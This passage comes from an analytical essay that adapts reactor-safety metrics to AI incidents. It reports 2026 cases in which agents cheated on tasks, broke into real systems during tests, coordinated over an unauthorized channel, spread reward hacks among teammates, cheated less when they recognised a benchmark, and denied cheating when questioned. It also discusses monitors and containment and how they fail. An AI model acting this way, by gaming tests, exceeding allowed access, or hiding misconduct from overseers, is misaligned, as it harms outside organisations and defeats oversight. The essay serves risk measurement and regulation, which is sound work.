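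None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on how often incidents may happen or escalate. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind wants a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed whether the model posed a "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later significantly harmful outcomes". This combines the action and its consequences, so a finding of low risk would not show whether such actions are rare or whether they seldom lead to serious harm. Anthropic considered the model the best aligned it had released, meaning that its behavior most closely matched what its developers intended.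 But Anthropic also found it more capable than any predecessor and therefore better at working around restrictions. Such a model could cause fewer incidents that are each harder to contain, much as better prevention at a reactor leaves fewer but worse accidents.

### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, but leaves it to each company to define its own risk thresholds. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

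- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The first three kinds of incident require that harm has already happened. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it excludes deception in tests designed to produce deception. A company would not normally have to report an agent that broke into a stranger's server and did no lasting damage.

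New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 covered more near misses than the final law. These included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Later amendments brought the law's definitions close to California's, so New York will receive reports of much the same incidents as California, but sooner.

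Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is broadly similar to the other two. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in a July 2026 summary, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could find incidents that a company had overlooked, but an audit does not by itself produce a rate of incidents or escalation.

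The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
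- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which all three companies have signed, a first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The code also calls for much more detail than California does, including when the incident began and ended, who was harmed, the chain of events and which safeguard failures contributed. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they should include data on any that seem connected to a serious incident.

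The White House made the broadest American demand. In a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the administration's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The task force did not cite a statute or name a penalty. It also did not define an incident, so the demand may or may not cover near misses.

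### How often models misbehave in tests

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published one of the widest comparisons of AI misbehavior, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each model, acting as an agent, cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

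An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space on storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest under the same test, which is good evidence that the models differ.

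It is not yet a frequency like CDF. The scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and the rate shows how often it takes it. If people set $N$ tasks a day, a share $o$ of them offer such an opportunity, and the agent cheats in a share $p$ of those, then

$$\text{incidents per day}=N\,o\,p$$

With 10 million tasks a day and an opportunity for an incident in one of every 1,000, Gray Swan's lowest rate would mean 80 incidents a day and its highest 6,280. The tracker measures $p$ but not $o$. It also gives each scenario equal weight, while a CCFP gives more weight to more frequent accidents.

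Even $p$ depends on the test. Gray Swan scored Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equally, but a researcher who posts as peralice tried them on a different set of tempting tasks and got average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) also reports that Fable 5.2's rate in one environment fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a low score may partly reflect the model recognizing that it is being tested, and the rate in ordinary use would be higher.

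The choice of denominator can affect a reported cheating rate more than the choice of model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared three audits of cheating on cybersecurity exercises. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from one set, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found it in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. Because the models succeeded in only 41.5 percent of attempts, successes that involved cheating made up about 15 percent of all attempts.

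Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, so someone has to examine the record of what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most of them did not admit it when questioned.

### How often they misbehave outside the tests

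Monitoring comes closer to measuring a true frequency because it counts what models do with whatever opportunities arise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from the company's automated monitoring. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 2 in a million. Both rates include only the cases that the monitoring caught. An agent may produce hundreds of completions during a task, and at 200 per task, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect about one task in 50.

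Counts of serious incidents are smaller and harder to compare. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Willison (2026) quoted a count of six runs across the three incidents, or about 1 run in 23,500.

The following week, AISI reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents Anthropic had just disclosed. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

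That is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Much of the gap is probably because AISI had switched on internet access, while Anthropic searched a large collection of runs in which access was possible. The definitions also differ, since an unsanctioned action need not involve breaking into anything.

Anthropic's count was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the July search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This makes the second count much more convincing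 than the first.

### What happened after the incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe cases, which the company sorted into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

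Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore learn how some incidents ended but cannot tell what fraction of all incidents those were. Anthropic was also the only investigator.

Dates are available for several of the events that Anthropic and the affected agencies disclosed:

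| Event, in 2026 | Happened | Found |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system | January | August |
| A model submitted a US visa application | May | Late September |
| A model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder | July | About two months later |
| A model submitted 19 more visa applications | August | Late September |

The State Department told Curi and colleagues that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports the delay in spotting the false tip. Most of the cases in the October report were found by the review of old transcripts that began in July, not by an alarm at the time.

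If nobody at the company knew about an incident for two months, a mild outcome over that time can't show how well its staff limit harm, because they did nothing to limit it. The harm was small because of what the model had done or how the organization at the other end handled it. For example, the fact that the State Department never processed a visa form is evidence about the State Department, not the company. Three Mile Island does provide evidence about its containment, which held through a hydrogen fire.

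One incident in the July disclosure gives more detail on the path from action to harm. A model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An analyst would need figures like these for every incident, but they do not give the odds that the package would have spread further if it had stayed online for a day.

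In its September assessment, Anthropic gave reasons to think the four cybersecurity incidents were limited in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercise, in some cases tried to stop, never tried to hide what they had done, and did not coordinate with other agents. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. So a model's restraint limited the harm in some runs but would be an unreliable last barrier.

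In response, Anthropic paused evaluations in August and, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), some training. It moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its former job. In October it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

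Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the new tools, a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to leave it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is mitigation in the sense used for reactors, because it takes effect after the model has begun to misbehave. Anthropic said that its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. This is a useful check against known events, but it does not measure the share of new incidents that the tooling would stop.

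### Why nobody can compute the ratio

Developers and outside testers measure the frequency of misbehavior better than its escalation. They run repeated tests, publish rates for many models and monitor some real use. For escalation, they have a handful of case histories, mostly written by the company involved.

The known cases can show how little those histories settle. As far as anyone has reported, none of the 2026 incidents caused severe harm. With the method used earlier for reactor accidents, the estimated escalation probability after $n$ incidents and no severe harm is $1/(n+2)$. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as one incident:

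| What is counted | Number | Estimated escalation probability |
|---|---|---|
| The testing partner whose setup led to all four cybersecurity incidents | 1 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | 4 | 0.17 |
| The six runs in the July disclosure | 6 | 0.13 |
| Those six runs, AISI's nine and the 20 visa applications | 35 | 0.03 |

The first row is there because a misconfiguration in one partner's tests connected the models to the internet in all four incidents, much as one flood damaged three reactors at Fukushima. The last row gives equal weight to a visa form and a break-in, although they are not equally good tests of whether an incident escalates. Without a common definition, a company could report a figure above or below one in ten from the same events.

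The second gap is the lack of a count of all incidents, including those that did not escalate. People usually notice a severe incident, but a minor one may go unnoticed in a transcript for months or never be found. Suppose investigators know of ten incidents, one of them severe, and have missed 90 minor ones. They would estimate the escalation probability at 10 percent when it was 1 percent. The reporting laws make this distortion worse, because three of California's four categories include only incidents that have already caused harm. The state will publish anonymized summaries of its reports from 2027. An analyst who calculated an escalation rate from them would be like an engineer estimating the probability of containment failure using only records of core damage accidents in which the containment had failed.

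The last thing missing is a record of what stopped each incident, how long that took and how much harm the incident had done by then. The EU's code of practice comes closest, since companies are expected to report the start and end dates, the chain of events and the harm under it. But this applies only to incidents that have already become serious, so companies do not have to keep the same record for those that a safeguard stopped in time.

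## Whether AI needs separate targets for incidents and escalation

Researchers have begun to apply the methods of reactor safety to AI. They have adopted defense in depth, limits on total risk and probabilistic risk assessment, but they have mostly not adopted the conditional containment failure probability.

### What researchers have proposed

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended defense in depth for the most capable AI systems. They took from nuclear power the principles that layers of defense should be independent, differ in design and include backups. But they advised against copying the nuclear model directly. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, engineers can estimate how often hardware fails, and operators can shut a plant down to a safe state. AI systems vary much more and change quickly. Ee and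 colleagues preferred to learn from cybersecurity, where defenders face opponents who search for weak points.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the total-risk view. For example, a company would decide in advance how far its model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. Because estimates of such risks are unreliable, the company would use this limit mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must add safeguards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PRA itself. Assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society and place each path in a broad band of likelihood and severity, because failure records are too few to support precise figures.

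The main recommendations of these works do not include a limit on the chance that an incident will escalate once it has begun. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it pairs each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on a test of hacking skill must have a specified level of security, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. This requirement applies once the model reaches that score, whether or not an incident has begun. A developer could meet the security standard without showing what would happen after a theft. The standard also follows from the test score and the risk limit, so it could be relaxed if they allowed it, whereas in 1980 the ACRS wanted a minimum for each layer.

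Few companies have adopted even this kind of pairing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company at 13 percent for its containment thresholds. The company listed measures to make hazards rarer and shorter, but did not specify how much containment each level of capability required. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds a similar gap in thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons, which has no number that anyone could enforce consistently.

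*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) simulates five stages: an agent cheats on a task, escapes its test environment, obtains usable access to an outside system, keeps that access, and avoids detection until it has had an effect there. The simulated chance of all five was 2.5 percent with weak controls and 0.3 percent with strong controls at every stage. Strong network isolation alone lowered it only to 1.9 percent. The inputs are assumed, so the percentages are not forecasts, and the simulation does not include a target. But an analyst with real data could estimate the escalation probability, meaning how often cheating leads to an undetected effect outside, by multiplying the probabilities of the last four stages, each conditional on the ones before.

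### Finding the counterparts of core damage and containment

An escalation target needs a starting event, something that can still limit the harm, and a definition of severe harm. These have clearer counterparts for some AI risks than for others.

| Reactor term | Misbehaving agent | Stolen model weights | Misuse by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | Agent does something its safeguards were meant to stop | Thief copies the weights | Model gives harmful help |
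| Containment | Limits on access, monitoring, staff who can stop it | Almost nothing the developer controls | Account closure, then police, suppliers and the target's own defenses |
| Large release | Severe harm to people or systems outside | Severe harm by anyone with a copy | A successful attack |

The comparison works best for the agent because its first forbidden action and any severe harm are separate events, and the developer can act between them. The misconfigured internet connection behind Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents is a counterpart of containment bypass.

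The one-in-ten target is harder to apply to AI agents, because they misbehave often, while core damage is very rare. In the earlier illustration, even the best-behaved model caused 80 incidents a day, or about 29,000 a year. If one in ten escalated, eight incidents a day would lead to severe harm. Keeping severe harm below one event per century would require an escalation probability below about 1 in 3 million. A one-in-ten target makes sense only if the starting event is much rarer and more serious, such as an agent gaining control of a system outside its developer's network.

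When the starting event is the theft of a model's weights, it also removes most of the containment. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further to weaken its refusals. Theft therefore resembles Chernobyl, where the power surge destroyed both the core and its enclosure. An analyst could instead choose an earlier starting event, an intruder entering the company's network, and treat limits on copying large files as containment. That gives the developer something to measure, but "release" then means the loss of the weights, and the calculation leaves out the harm the thief does with them. Campos and colleagues use "containment" largely for security against theft, which counts as prevention in the table.

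Misuse falls between the two. If someone needs a model's help for weeks to attack a network, the developer can notice and close the account. If one answer is enough, closing the account achieves little, and any remaining protection depends on other people. The developer cannot test whether the police would find the person or whether a supplier would refuse to sell the materials. A target for this case would measure society's defenses more than the company's.

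*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The comparison suits a paper about who should pay for a catastrophe, but a conditional target needs to start from an earlier event, because a takeover is already the severe harm that containment should prevent.

### Why a single figure may not be enough

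As with reactors, the first reason for setting two targets is doubt about the risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that past AI incidents provide little data, that nobody understands well why models fail, and that companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. They also warn that a limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One of their remedies is to split a risk into several events and have different people estimate each. Separate figures for incidents and escalation would be a simple version of this, and an outsider could check each figure on its own.

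A single figure also lets a developer rely on the model's training alone. Suppose developer A has 1,000 incidents a year and one in 100,000 escalates, while developer B has one incident a year and one in 100 escalates. Each expects one severe harm per century. If both have overlooked a situation that causes 100 more incidents a year, and these escalate at the same rates as the others, A's expected severe harms rise from 0.01 to 0.011 a year, while B's rise from 0.01 to 1.01.

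Developer A is instead vulnerable to underestimating its escalation probability. If that probability is really one in 1,000, it can expect a severe harm every year. Separate limits on incident frequency and escalation probability would protect against both kinds of error.

A version of Chauncey Starr's argument that a reactor's owner has its own reasons to prevent a meltdown also applies to AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that the standard method of training models on human ratings is commercially valuable because it makes them more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Companies would pay for much of that training even if no regulator required it. They have less commercial reason to build controls that mainly protect people other than their customers, so a regulator might need to ask for those separately.

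### Opponents, copies and harm that nobody can undo

A CCFP is an average over accidents whose path nobody chooses, such as those caused by earthquakes. A hacker looks for the weakest point, and a capable AI agent may too. Suppose a developer's controls block 99 of 100 possible routes out of a system. If incidents took routes at random, one in 100 would get out, but an opponent who discovers the open route will use it every time. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar point about the AI system itself, which may find ways to fail that its assessors never listed. An escalation probability measured last month may therefore be wrong today, even if the developer has changed nothing.

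This objection is strong against treating the figure as a fixed property of a system. It is weaker against a target that the developer must keep meeting while testers are free to look for new routes. The result would still depend on how good those testers were compared with the real opponents.

Copies of a model can also act together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Ozer and colleagues, an independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages over an unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behavior spread through the group, but it's unclear how strongly, since an agent probably had to be looking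 for ways to cheat before it found the channel.

With that many agents, a target for each one means little. If each of 700 agents had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing severe harm, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1-0.999^{700}\approx0.50$$

A regulator would have to count the whole event as one incident and set the limit for that. This would also prevent a developer from counting 699 harmless agents as 699 successes.

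An escalation target is of little use for harm that nobody can undo. Once a thief has published a model's weights or a dangerous set of instructions, no later action can recall every copy, so a regulator would do better to limit how often the theft or disclosure happens. The target would still apply to agents whose actions take time and need continued access.

### When the same cause weakens several layers

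Defense in depth, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, needs independent layers, and Dung and Mai show how much that independence matters. With ten layers that each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

One paper examines how seven ways of making AI systems safe might fail under seven conditions, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. In this comparison, the training methods that are easiest to adopt had almost all their weaknesses in common. The comparison rests on the two authors' judgment, not measurements. Because it leaves out monitoring and limits on access, it is mainly a warning against stacking one kind of training on another. The shared weaknesses support a separate standard for containment, provided the containment does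 not depend on the same training.

Layers of defense can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some attacks are harder to stop. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of defenses that the testers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when they controlled for the difficulty of the attacks.

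This matters for an escalation target because the second layer meets only the attacks that beat the first. Suppose 99 percent of attacks are easy and each of two layers misses 1 percent of them, while the other 1 percent are hard and each layer misses 90 percent of those. Tested on all attacks, each layer fails only 1.9 percent of the time. But given that the first has failed, the second fails with probability

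$$\frac{0.99\times0.01^2+0.01\times0.9^2}{0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.9}\approx0.43$$

A developer who reported 1.9 percent as the escalation probability would be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

### How cheating spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides the best experimental evidence of a shared cause in AI. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent was given a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote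 code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer to pass it.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After that round, 94 percent of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

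Agents on a team are weaker checks on one another when a shared record can lead them all to cheat. If each of four agents cheats 4 percent of the time and they act independently, all four cheat about 3 times in a million. When the record contains an accepted cheat, each agent cheats 94 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives a 78 percent chance that all four cheat. The record is a shared cause, like the flood that reached every generator in the basement at Fukushima. The result also supports separate targets for incidents and escalation, since a developer who tested agents only on their own would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

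Detecting a cheat did not contain it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it next also cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. An escalation target would therefore have to measure whether the incident stops, because a target based on how often the monitor catches incidents would miss much of the problem.

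Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in some cases. When an honest agent posted one in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, but 82 percent did if it had. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Over three further rounds, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

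Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. This kind of isolation resembles a containment wall more than a rejection label does.

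The results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Opus model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and nobody was harmed, so the study measures how an incident spreads, not how often it becomes severe.

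Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating has also spread in a similar way without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One redefined symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

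### How many incidents it takes to check a target

Suppose a developer has had $n$ independent incidents and none has escalated. If the true escalation probability were $q$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below $q$, the developer needs enough incidents to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

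For a target of one in ten, this gives 29 incidents, as it did for core damage accidents, and for one in 1,000 it gives 2,995. A single escalation raises the 29 to 46. The incidents also have to be independent, so four with a single cause, like Anthropic's, would provide much less evidence than four independent ones.

The better the prevention, the longer this takes:

| Incidents per year | Years to show that fewer than 1 in 10 escalate | Years to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 escalate |
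|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 300 |
| 1 | 29 | 2,995 |

A developer that cuts its incidents from 100 a year to one has made people safer, but it now needs 29 years instead of four months to show that it meets the easier target. By then it will have replaced its models and controls many times, so the early incidents will provide little evidence about the current models and controls.

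A limit on total risk is also hard to verify. Showing with 95 percent confidence that severe harm happens less than once a century takes about 300 years without any, however the developer divides the work between prevention and mitigation. Separate targets for incidents and escalation have an advantage because the developer can collect evidence for each in a different way. If monitoring finds four serious incidents in a year, the underlying rate is below ten a year with 95 percent confidence. If the developer could then stage 2,995 realistic incidents without an escalation, the two results together would show with at least 90 percent confidence that severe harm happens less than once a century.

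### The ratio rewards harmless incidents

An escalation target also has the same arithmetic flaw as the CCFP. If two of a developer's 20 incidents in a year escalate, another 180 harmless incidents would improve the ratio from one in ten to one in 100 without reducing severe harm.

The fault is worse for AI than for reactors. No reactor owner would damage a core to improve a ratio, since that would destroy the plant. An AI developer can easily add harmless incidents by tolerating minor misbehavior or by counting trivial errors, such as misfiled forms, as incidents. A regulator could require developers to report the numbers of incidents and severe harms alongside the ratio, which would expose this practice but leave the target easy to meet. Measuring the ratio on a fixed set of staged incidents would remove the incentive to add harmless ones, because the developer could not change the mix.

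### What drills can stand in for

In a drill, testers would start an incident on purpose and see whether the controls stop it. They might give an agent a stolen password, or put an accepted cheat in a team's record, and measure how far the agents get before someone shuts them down. Drills could start from the stages in the simulation by Ozer and colleagues. A drill that began after an agent had escaped would test only the later defenses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a ladder of responses that begins with closer monitoring and isolating the affected systems. A drill could measure how long staff take to reach each step.

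Vaid's experiments resemble drills, and one result shows how a drill can mislead when its starting event is staged. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. A drill based on the experimenters' version would have suggested that agents copy cheats less than a quarter as often as they did when another agent wrote them. Models may also recognize a drill. In peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in one environment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Staff who expect a drill may respond faster than they would on an ordinary night.

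More realistic drills can be dangerous. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion all began as tests. To test whether an agent can reach the outside world, testers need an environment with plausible ways out, and an error can make one of them real. They could use a copy of the company's network with no outside connection, but the copy may lack the misconfiguration that would let an agent escape.

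Drills also cover only the incidents that somebody thought of, so they leave the same gap as a PRA that misses a hazard. Suppose 2,995 clean drills have shown that fewer than one in 1,000 incidents of the drilled kinds escalate. If 5 percent of real incidents are of a kind nobody drilled, and half of those escalate, the overall probability of escalation is about 2.5 percent. The developer would still meet a target of one in ten but would miss a target of one in 1,000 by a factor of about 25. More drills of the same kinds would not reveal the shortfall.
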